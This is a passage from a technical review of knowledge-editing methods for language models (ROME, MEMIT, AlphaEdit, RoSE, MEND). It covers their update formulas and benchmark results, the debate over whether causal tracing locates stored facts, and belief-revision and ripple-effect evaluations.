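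Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning, which trains the weights of one layer on the new statement, and with constrained fine-tuning, which caps the change to any single weight. They also tested two hypernetworks, KE and MEND, which are auxiliary networks trained on many examples to predict the weight change for a new fact.

The existing benchmark was zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a set of questions and answers. Each of the 10,000 test records contained a fact to insert, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. ROME reached 99.8% efficacy on GPT-2 XL, but plain fine-tuning reached 99.6%. On paraphrases, ROME scored lower than versions of KE and MEND trained on zsRE, which reached 90.0% and 99.3%. The specificity test hardly distinguished the editors. All scored between 23% and 25%, as did the unedited model, because an edit is unlikely to disturb a fact picked at random.

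They therefore built CounterFact, which contains 21,919 false statements to insert, such as one that puts the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model gives these statements a low probability before editing, so an editing method gets no credit for statements that were already fairly probable. Each record has two rewordings and ten neighbourhood prompts about subjects that share the original answer, such as the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. These subjects lie close to the edited one in the model's internal space, so a careless edit is most likely to change the answers about them too.

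The table shows the main results as percentages. An edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, and a neighbourhood prompt succeeds if the true object remains more probable than the new one.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
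| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning GPT-J succeeded on every edit, but the model then got nearly 90% of the neighbourhood prompts wrong. When an edit changed the location of one Parisian landmark, the model's answers about the others changed too. With constrained fine-tuning, edits often failed to carry over to reworded prompts. Only ROME did well on both rewordings and neighbourhood prompts. An editor based on Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons had only 28.7% efficacy on GPT-2 XL.

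These scores are more lenient than they look, because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one, even if the model's answer is something else. A model that ranked the two at random would still score about 50%. The size of the gap between their probabilities is more informative. On reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL, the new object was ahead by an average of 62.7 percentage points after ROME, 46.6 after fine-tuning and 12.2 after MEND.

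The results were similar in longer texts. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the ROME-edited model wrote about his work with a fellow physician and still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. After the same edit with KE or MEND, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist too. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the inserted fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

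### Thousands of edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied it repeatedly to GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. It performed well for 10 edits but had begun to deteriorate at 32. Their method, MEMIT, solves for all the edits together and divides the change among several layers.

Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of M₁ their values. MEMIT drops ROME's strict constraint and adds the squared errors on the new pairs to those on the old ones. The best change to W is then

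Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = M₁ − WK₁ holds the gap for each new fact, and C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over Wikipedia text, multiplied by a constant λ. A typical λ is 15,000, which amounts to protecting 15,000 old keys. The larger it is, the more the old facts count against the new ones.

In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ = diag(4, 1), this formula adds (0.22, 0.89) to the second row of W. The output for the common key now shifts by 0.22 instead of 0.4, but the edited key returns (1, 2.11) instead of (1, 3). MEMIT thus makes a less exact edit but disturbs other outputs less. Meng and colleagues think this is why ROME generalizes better, but is slightly less specific, when there are only a few edits.

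MEMIT can make up for such shortfalls in later layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact it first searches for the hidden state z that the last subject token should have after layer 8, much as ROME searches for v\*. It then works upwards from layer 3. If h is the current hidden state after layer 8, the edit at layer l aims to add

(z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

to that layer's output. Layer 3 should supply a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 everything that is left. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each layer, because a change in layer 3 alters the keys that reach layer 4. Spreading the work keeps the change to each matrix small, which earlier research had associated with more robust edits.

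The main test inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J. On zsRE, where the inserted facts were true, MEMIT reached 96.7% efficacy and 89.7% on paraphrases, while specificity barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. On CounterFact, it reached 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalization and 73.7% specificity (down from 83.5%). ROME scored almost exactly 50% on all three measures, as one would expect if the model could no longer distinguish the old objects from the new. MEND barely changed the model. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% efficacy but left the model unable to write coherent text. MEMIT's scores were only slightly lower in the larger GPT-NeoX than in GPT-J.

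The 10,000 edits took over seven hours, but most of that time was spent on searches for z that could have run in parallel. Some relations, such as the sport an athlete plays, were harder to change than others with every editing method.

### Keeping out of the way of old knowledge

Both ROME and MEMIT weigh old knowledge against new and accept some disturbance. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule it out. If K₀ holds the keys worth preserving and a change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then

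(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer treats each of those keys exactly as before. Such a change lies in what mathematicians call the null space of K₀. It acts only in directions that the preserved keys do not use.

AlphaEdit finds these directions from the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, with K₀ estimated from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. The eigenvalue of each direction measures how much the keys use it. Since real eigenvalues are hardly ever exactly zero, the method counts any direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as free. It collects the free directions as the columns of a matrix Û and forms P = ÛÛᵀ, which removes everything else from a vector. The update is

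Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

K_p contains the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits do not overwrite them, and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large changes. The formula is close to MEMIT's, but the projection P replaces C₀. If the second entry of C in the small example were 0.001 instead of 1, AlphaEdit would treat the second axis as free to change and put the entire change there, so the output for the common key (1, 0) would not change.

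Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, in successive batches of 100. AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy and 94.2% generalization, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's advantage depends on the model. In GPT-J, MEMIT already had 98.6% efficacy, and AlphaEdit improved mainly on specificity.

Specificity in Llama 3 fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit, although the method is supposed to leave preserved knowledge unchanged. The guarantee covers only the keys in the sample, and it is approximate because of the 0.01 cut-off. The keys for neighbouring landmarks may still have components in the directions that AlphaEdit treats as free to edit.

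Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores on the original models and then tested the method on others. Efficacy on CounterFact was 99.8% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% in Gemma 2 and 48.9% in Phi-3. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, so a change to W may not produce the proportional change in the hidden state that AlphaEdit relies on. The result for Phi-3 is hard to interpret because it scored close to 50% on almost everything before any edit.

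The three methods have more in common than their formulas suggest. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents ROME and MEMIT as two versions of a single objective, one with an exact constraint and the other with a squared error. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, extend this to AlphaEdit by giving each part of the objective its own weight:

λ₁‖W′K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖W′K₀ − V₀‖²

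If λ₁ grows without limit, the new facts must hold exactly, as in ROME. If λ₂ grows without limit, the outputs for the preserved keys must not change, as in AlphaEdit. MEMIT keeps both finite, so it enforces neither condition exactly.

In practice, corrections arrive over time, and making edits in sequence does more damage than solving for them together. Liu and colleagues derived an update that avoids the extra damage by keeping a running sum over the keys edited so far. After each edit, it produces the same matrix as a single batch of all the edits so far, apart from rounding errors.

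### The covariance trap

Editing two facts about one subject, such as Apple's chief executive and its headquarters, requires the same key to return two different values. MEMIT-Merge, an extension of MEMIT, instead searches for a single value that produces both answers. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that the edited model then gives the new answers when the prompt has the same form as the edit, but often fails when the prompt is a question or an instruction.

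The form of the prompt matters because a question or an instruction puts different words before "Apple", which slightly changes the key. The keys for different forms were very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.88–0.92, where 1 means the same direction. It is puzzling that such a small difference undoes the edit.

To explain it, the researchers measured two quantities on 200 samples in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The *tolerance radius* is the amount of random noise that can be added to v\* before the model starts to lose the new answer. It averaged 92.9 for single edits but only 23.3 for joint edits, since one value must meet several requirements. The *activation deviation* is the change in the update's output when the key for the original wording is replaced by the key for another wording, ‖Δ(k̃ − k)‖. It averaged 26.1 with the standard formula, slightly more than the joint-edit radius, and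 17.4 with C replaced by the identity matrix.

The worked example shows how C can have this effect. Suppose a rewording moves the key from (1, 1) to (1, 0.8), along the rare axis. The update's output then changes by 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 with C, but by only 0.2 with the identity. The inverse of C exaggerates differences in rare directions, which the researchers call the covariance trap. If the rewording instead moves the key along the common axis, to (0.8, 1), C reduces the change to 0.08. The trap therefore depends on the direction in which rewordings move the keys. Liu and colleagues argue that any rewording moves them at least slightly in the rarest directions, where C⁻¹ is large enough for even a slight move to cause the problem.

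Their remedy, RoSE, replaces C with the identity matrix. It also searches for v\* using several forms of each prompt, averaging the gradients within each relation before combining the relations. On 2,000 instruction-style queries in Qwen, RoSE achieved 86.7% efficacy, compared with 75.5% for MEMIT-Merge, and 63.8% success on paraphrases, compared with 52.8%. Its specificity was only half a point lower. The gains in Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

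The comparison of 26.1 with 23.3 is not strong evidence by itself, because both numbers are averages and the radius describes random noise, whereas a rewording shifts the value in a particular direction. Testing RoSE's two changes separately gives better evidence. Each improved on MEMIT-Merge without the other, so the benefit of removing C does not depend on the more varied prompts. RoSE needs all the new facts about a subject at once, which makes it unsuitable for corrections that arrive one by one.

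Liu and colleagues go further and call C redundant. Keys for different subjects are already almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in one comparison, so an edit to one subject should hardly affect another. This may hold for facts about named entities, but a layer also processes program code and arithmetic. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Moir* that C matters a great deal for these. They estimated C from samples that the model generated, each starting from a random token, rather than from Wikipedia. With this C, Qwen3-8B still solved 79.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, after a batch of 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, compared with 10.9% when C came from Wikipedia.

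Both results follow from the same property of the formula. An editor that estimates C from encyclopedia articles treats the directions used for mathematics as rare and pushes its changes into them. Dropping C would remove that bias, but also the protection for directions that are in constant use. RoSE's tests covered rewordings and other facts but not mathematics after thousands of edits, so they do not show that an editor can work without C at that scale.

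### Other families of editor

ROME and its successors calculate a weight change from a theory of how the layer works, which hypernetworks don't need. MEND, for example, is trained to turn the gradient that fine-tuning on the new fact would use into a more precise update. An edit takes about a tenth of a second, but the hypernetwork first needs hours or days of training. Early versions also performed poorly with many edits. In the MEMIT tests, MEND's performance was already declining at six simultaneous edits. But more recently, *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its editor, StableEdit, remained effective over a sequence of 2 million edits.

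External-memory editors leave the original weights untouched. SERAC, an early example, stores edits separately and sends questions about them through a second set of parameters, while all other questions go to the original model. Other editors add adapters or side networks. This design largely protects existing knowledge. According to Kwon and colleagues, however, these editors slow the model down, handle complex reasoning poorly and cannot truly remove information. They also provide little evidence about where the model stores facts, since they can work without that information.

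An edit stored in an external memory is easy to undo, because deleting the entry restores the old behaviour. A weight edit can also be undone, even by someone who doesn't have the original weights or know what was changed. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, split an edited matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of these had almost the same direction as ROME's update. Removing it restored the model's original answer in 87% of cases, and removing the 11 largest did so in 94.5%. The best results were about 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen2.5, where the edit was spread over more components.

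They also trained a model to predict the inserted object from the edited matrix alone, and it was right in 88–99% of cases, depending on the edited language model and the variant of ROME. ROME's edits are therefore easier to detect than their small side effects suggest. The reversals also show that ROME adds a component for "Paris" strong enough to outweigh the old association with "Seattle", most of which remains in the matrix.

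## Whether a fact's location shows where to edit it

ROME and MEMIT change weights in layers that their designers chose with the help of causal tracing. This locate-then-edit approach rests on four premises:

1. Causal tracing finds where a model recalls a fact.
2. The model stores the fact where it recalls it.
3. The best place to change a stored fact is where the model stores it.
4. If an edit to a layer succeeds, that layer stored the fact.

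Picking a layer from a trace relies on the first three assumptions, and taking ROME's success as evidence about storage relies on the fourth. ROME's scores measure only what the edited model outputs, so they could be just as high if all four were false.

Using localization to choose which layers to edit is still common. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) calls ranking layers by causal tracing a principled basis for choosing where to edit. Kwon and colleagues edit the six adjacent layers with the largest combined indirect effect, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3–10 of Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of severing the MLP layers and severing attention differ most.

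### How precisely tracing locates recall

Traces averaged over many facts are fairly consistent. In Llama 3.1 8B, Kwon and colleagues found the peak at layer 4 of 32 in both the base model and the instruction-tuned version. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares two ordinary language models with two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. All four showed the familiar effect in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, but it was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

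Traces of single facts are much less stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, using three wordings. The trace peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The model may recall the fact at different depths depending on the wording, or the trace may partly reflect the wording itself. Either way, a single trace cannot identify the layer that holds the fact.

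Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J. For many of them, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4–9, where ROME and MEMIT edit successfully, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. The result also depends on how many layers are restored at once. With a window of ten layers, the effect reported for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1–10, which favours layer 5 over the layers below it. With narrower windows, the peaks moved towards the first and last layers.

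### Whether MLP layers store what they help recall

Tracing measures activations, so drawing conclusions about the weights requires a further argument. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) question that argument. The thesis, which they attribute to both Dai and colleagues and Meng and colleagues, is that models recall facts from their MLP weights much as one looks up entries in a key-value memory.

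They applied Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons to grammar. BERT had to choose between sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The same neuron turned up for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Another turned up for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". The small number of neurons means little, given how the search is tuned, but their recurrence across nouns is notable. These neurons were in BERT's top layers, like the neurons for facts.

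Setting the plural neuron to zero made other plural words less likely too, including "both" and "several", which had not been part of the search. It also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" usually occurs with plural nouns, but English also allows "scattered rioting", so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in only 1.7–47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

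They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their examples of ROME's failures support this conclusion. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that changed whom to see for a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

The grammar experiment shows that the search is not specific to facts. It is weaker evidence that the layers don't store facts, since the same layers could store both facts and habits of wording. ROME's failures are also to be expected from its design. An edit applies to one subject's key, and a prompt that begins with "Ottawa" produces a different key, so the edit would miss that prompt whatever the layer had stored before.

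### Whether tracing predicts successful edits

If the best place to edit a fact is where tracing locates it, edits to layer 6 should work best for the facts with the largest tracing effects at layer 6. Hase and colleagues tested this on their 652 facts, all of which GPT-J completed correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at layer 6, its default, and at eight other layers from 1 to 28. They measured success by the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

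rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Raising the probability from 0.20 to 0.80 would score 0.75. To measure the tracing effect, they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers and divided the indirect effect by the total effect. They used the token with the largest effect at each layer.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. In regressions predicting the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

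ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so tracing has little variation to explain, and the 94.7% presumably reflects mainly the failures at the last layer. Reworded prompts offer a better test. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance on those prompts, but tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and for a different method of locating facts that sets MLP outputs to zero. It even held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where one would expect location to matter most.

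Replacing a fact may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues devised four other editing problems, some of which resemble tracing more closely. They tried each with ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or of five. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the right answer is "Spain". The table shows the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the choice of layer explains, and how many percentage points the tracing effect adds.

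| Problem | Aim of the edit | ROME: layer | ROME: tracing adds | Fine-tuning five layers: layer | Fine-tuning five layers: tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | make "Sweden" more likely | 94.7 | 0.1 | 77.5 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | make the corrupted run's answer more likely | 29.4 | 1.5 | 75.1 | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | make "Spain" less likely | 85.7 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 0.2 |
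| Fact amplification | make "Spain" more likely | 88.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | make "Spain" more likely when noise obscures the subject | 42.2 | 0.3 | 63.4 | 3.2 |

Causal tracing did not help with erasing facts, although knowing where a fact is stored should make it easier to erase. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which has the same noisy input and the same aim as causal tracing but little practical use. The gain was only 3.2 points, the largest for any combination of problem and method.

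Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer might then override information from other layers. They find this surprising, because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a transformer. They acknowledge that the results might differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

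Their result concerns the choice of layer for a particular fact. Tracing is still useful, since it drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

### Tests on newer models

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) searched for the best layer to edit by editing each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with a variant of ROME. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset.

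Editing every fact at the same layer usually worked almost as well as editing each at its own best layer. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, the success rates were 98.7% and 100%. The gap was wider on WikiBio, where the rates for Gemma3 were 85.4% and 93.0%. But the layer chosen by causal tracing reached only 68.2%. Another fixed layer did much better, so ignoring differences between facts was not tracing's main shortcoming here. The depth of the best layers differed between models but varied little between datasets.

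Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also devised a shortcut. For a sample of edits, they compute how the loss changes with a layer's weights when the prompt ends with the old answer, and again when it ends with the new one. If these gradients are g_old and g_new, the layer's score is the sum of

g_old · g_new

over the sample. A high score means that the same small changes to the layer's weights would make both answers more likely, or both less likely. In GPT-2 XL, this method usually chose better layers than tracing, but its overall score was only 1.9% higher on average. Layers chosen by tracing also did better than random ones, so tracing provides some useful information about a model as a whole.

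Park and Jo found a similar pattern in diffusion models. MEMIT worked best at the last subject token and much less well at tokens after the subject, as tracing would suggest. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers, but the best range overlapped with the tracing peak without matching it, so they chose the layers by measuring edit success directly.

With some editors, the choice of layers makes little difference to how often edits succeed. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trains a hypernetwork to edit Gemma3. Edits to the last three layers succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. On one measure of generalization, however, the last three layers scored 70.9% and the traced layers 75.0%.

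### Locating the difference between two answers

One reason for the mismatch may be that tracing studies the old answer, whereas an edit has to produce a new one. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, therefore looked for the layers where a model treats the two answers differently. They converted the hidden states of LLaMA-7B into rankings of the vocabulary for 10,000 prompts and followed the positions of both answers:

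- In the low layers, the old answer rises sharply in the ranking at the last subject token, while the new answer hardly rises.
- In the middle layers, both answers rise at the final token, probably because attention extracts anything that fits the relation.
- In the early high layers, the old answer becomes more probable at the final token and the new one falls in the ranking.

If this is right, the low and high layers both need editing, but the middle layers do not. The researchers' method, JEEP, changes MLP layers in both regions. It searches for the two target hidden states together, so that the edits do not conflict, and then calculates the weight changes with MEMIT's formula.

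After 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-7B, JEEP's combined score for efficacy, generalization and specificity was 85.9. Editing only the low layers scored 84.1, and editing only the high layers scored 66.3. When JEEP searched for the two targets separately, its score fell to 83.3, below that of the low layers alone. The benefit of adding the high layers is therefore real but small, and it depends on coordinating the edits. The poor result for the high layers alone also limits the idea that one can edit almost anywhere. ROME can insert a single fact at most depths, but sites may differ far more when they have to accommodate thousands. (The high-layer edits also act at the final token instead of the subject, so depth is not the only difference.)

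### Editing the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply more directly to Hase and colleagues. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but blame the way it locates facts. Tracing scores a component by its effect on the final answer. They argue that this favours components that extract the answer and put it into the required format, and that editing these components can leave the fact retrievable with other prompts. They looked instead for the MLP layers that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject.

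Their main test used athletes and their sports in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. For CounterFact, which has too many possible answers for probing, they identified the components that directly affect the final scores, then chose the MLP layers that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen layers and compared the result with fine-tuning traced components, random components or the whole model. The chosen layers, traced components and random components contained equal numbers of weights.

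After editing models to change the sport of 16 or 64 athletes, they asked about those athletes in multiple-choice questions, a format the edits had not used. Models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer more than 40% more often than those edited at other sites. They then retrained each model on the original sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information in models edited at traced components, compared with about 20% in models edited at the lookup layers. Probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited at traced components.

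The probe result follows partly from the method, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and retraining tests don't have this problem, but the retraining test was informative only for this one task. On CounterFact, none of the edited models recovered the original answers. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, for example, most sites worked about equally well.

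Guo and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Edits at many layers can make the model produce a new answer to one prompt, but the choice of layer seems to matter much more for removing the old answer so that other formats or further training don't bring it back. Niu and colleagues also reject Hase and colleagues' suggestion that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not help anyone change its behaviour. They expect it to help, provided researchers look beyond the MLP layers.

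### What a successful edit shows about storage

Successfully changing a fact by editing a layer does not show that the layer stored the fact. Suppose a model adds the outputs of two layers, 3 from the first and 0 from the second. Changing the second layer's output to 2 raises the total to 5, although that layer stored nothing before the edit. Similarly, an edited transformer layer can add enough evidence for "Paris" to outweigh "Seattle", even if that layer was not the source of "Seattle".

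*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a small network in which this looks convincingly like a discovery. For an input x, the three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x. The output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1, so it always equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

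Now suppose the input is 3, and a researcher copies one component of the hidden state from a run with input 5. The component lies along the diagonal between the first two units, and copying it changes the hidden state from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes

0 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5

The third unit still has a value of 3, and the change came through a unit that normally does nothing, even though the researcher seems to have found where the network represents its input.

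The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing "John gave a book to" with the right name. Changing one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although replacing the layer's entire activation slightly increased that preference. When they left out the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They propose that edits like ROME's can also work through such normally inactive routes, which would explain why edit success doesn't match tracing results.

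The quality of an edit can also give a false impression of where a behavior is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector at each. The same procedure worked much less well at random heads, which seemed to confirm that the probes had found the right location. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and both came close to fine-tuning all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of those five had stood out in the probing.

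Truthfulness is a general trait rather than a single fact, so these results may not fully carry over to editing facts. But ROME also searches for the best vector at whatever layer it edits. Its success therefore shows that later layers can turn a suitable vector at that site into the new answer, but not that the site's weights stored the old answer.

Stronger evidence that a site stores a fact would come from comparing equally well-optimized edits there and at other sites, and from checking whether the old answer survives in other formats or returns with retraining. Guo and colleagues' experiments come closest, but their lookup layers might be a bottleneck that information from other parts of the model has to pass through, rather than the place where the sports are stored.

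## What a successful edit must change and what it must leave alone

Suppose an edit makes GPT-2 XL complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris". The model should then also put the Space Needle in France, name the Seine as the river that flows through the tower's city, and leave the tower out of a list of sights in Seattle. Its answers about the tower's height, the location of the Eiffel Tower and the name of Seattle's baseball team should stay the same.

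Some questions about an edit's consequences have no settled answer. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, someone may have moved it there, or it may always have stood there. If it always stood there, Paris may have hosted the 1962 World's Fair, for which Seattle actually built the tower, or Seattle may have held the fair without it.

The standard measures leave most of this out. Efficacy and generalization test the edited statement and its rewordings, and specificity mostly tests statements about other subjects. An edit could therefore score 100% on all three even if the model's output still placed the Space Needle in the United States.

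### Belief revision

Philosophers study the general problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, which they call belief revision. In the classical theory, published by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson in 1985, the agent keeps its beliefs consistent and gives up those that explain the least. Philosophers have proposed many rules for choosing which beliefs to give up but have not agreed on one. Bayesian theories replace all-or-nothing beliefs with probabilities. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, take the Bayesian agent as their gold standard, but argue that it is often still unclear what an edit should achieve.

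One of their examples is the edit "Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots." Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, so it is unclear what probability the edited model should assign to Obama being American. Edits that only deny a fact often have the same problem. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be almost anywhere.

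The right conclusion to draw from a new fact also depends on what the model already believes. Suppose every raven seen so far was black, and only one object in the world is still unseen. If that object turns out to be a green apple, all ravens are black. But if billions of objects are still unseen, finding a green apple is almost no evidence that all ravens are black. Two rational agents can therefore learn the same fact and draw different conclusions. Yet Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that took a model's background beliefs into account when judging its answers.

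Edits also lack context. A typical one is just the prompt "The Space Needle is in" and the answer "London", with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A person who heard this might wonder whether the speaker was joking. Developers may want a model to accept any correction from them but to resist false claims from users, and the usual tests do not distinguish these cases. The most drastic edits would be the best test of whether a method can change core beliefs, but their consequences are the hardest to work out. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

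A language model also may not have a single set of beliefs to revise. It learned from text by many authors and may reproduce different authors' views in different contexts, so an edit might change only some of those views. Even if the model has beliefs of its own, a few training steps on one sentence won't necessarily cause anything like rational revision, because ordinary training didn't teach the model to do that.

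### A world where the right answer is known

To avoid some of these problems, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right response to every edit. They took entities from the database Wikidata and made some of their properties depend on others. For example, a person's occupation depended on where the person had studied. They then generated 204 million tokens of text about this world and trained a small transformer with 83 million weights on that text. The transformer learned more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

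They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. It calculates a person's likely occupation by adding up the possibilities for each school:

p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) · p(school | person)

As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of school A's graduates become architects, but only 5% of school B's do. If there is a 10% chance that Arthur Green went to A and a 90% chance he went to B, the probability that he is an architect is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.105. An edit that raises the chance of A to 95% should raise this probability to about 0.57.

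The transformer did not make this kind of inference. The researchers edited it with a rank-one form of fine-tuning that performs about as well as ROME. After the edits, the transformer completed every edited statement correctly, and its answers about other subjects hardly changed. But in the cases where the Bayesian model's answer to a dependent question changed, the transformer gave the new answer only 1% of the time. For example, after an edit to where Grace Stone Coates had studied, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not. The transformer did not even treat the edited sentence as true when the words "is true" followed it.

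The editing method may not be the only cause of these failures, because the transformer's probabilities were already inconsistent before any edit. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation often did not add up to one, as they should. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model with better logical abilities might do better.

### Ripple effects in pretrained models

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested similar inferences in pretrained models. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits: 2,000 recent additions to Wikidata, 1,000 false statements about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19–27 test questions on average. The table shows what these questions test, using an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas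 Carminowe.

| Test | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | Carminowe's profession is among the professions of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson, which is Prince's full name |
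| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

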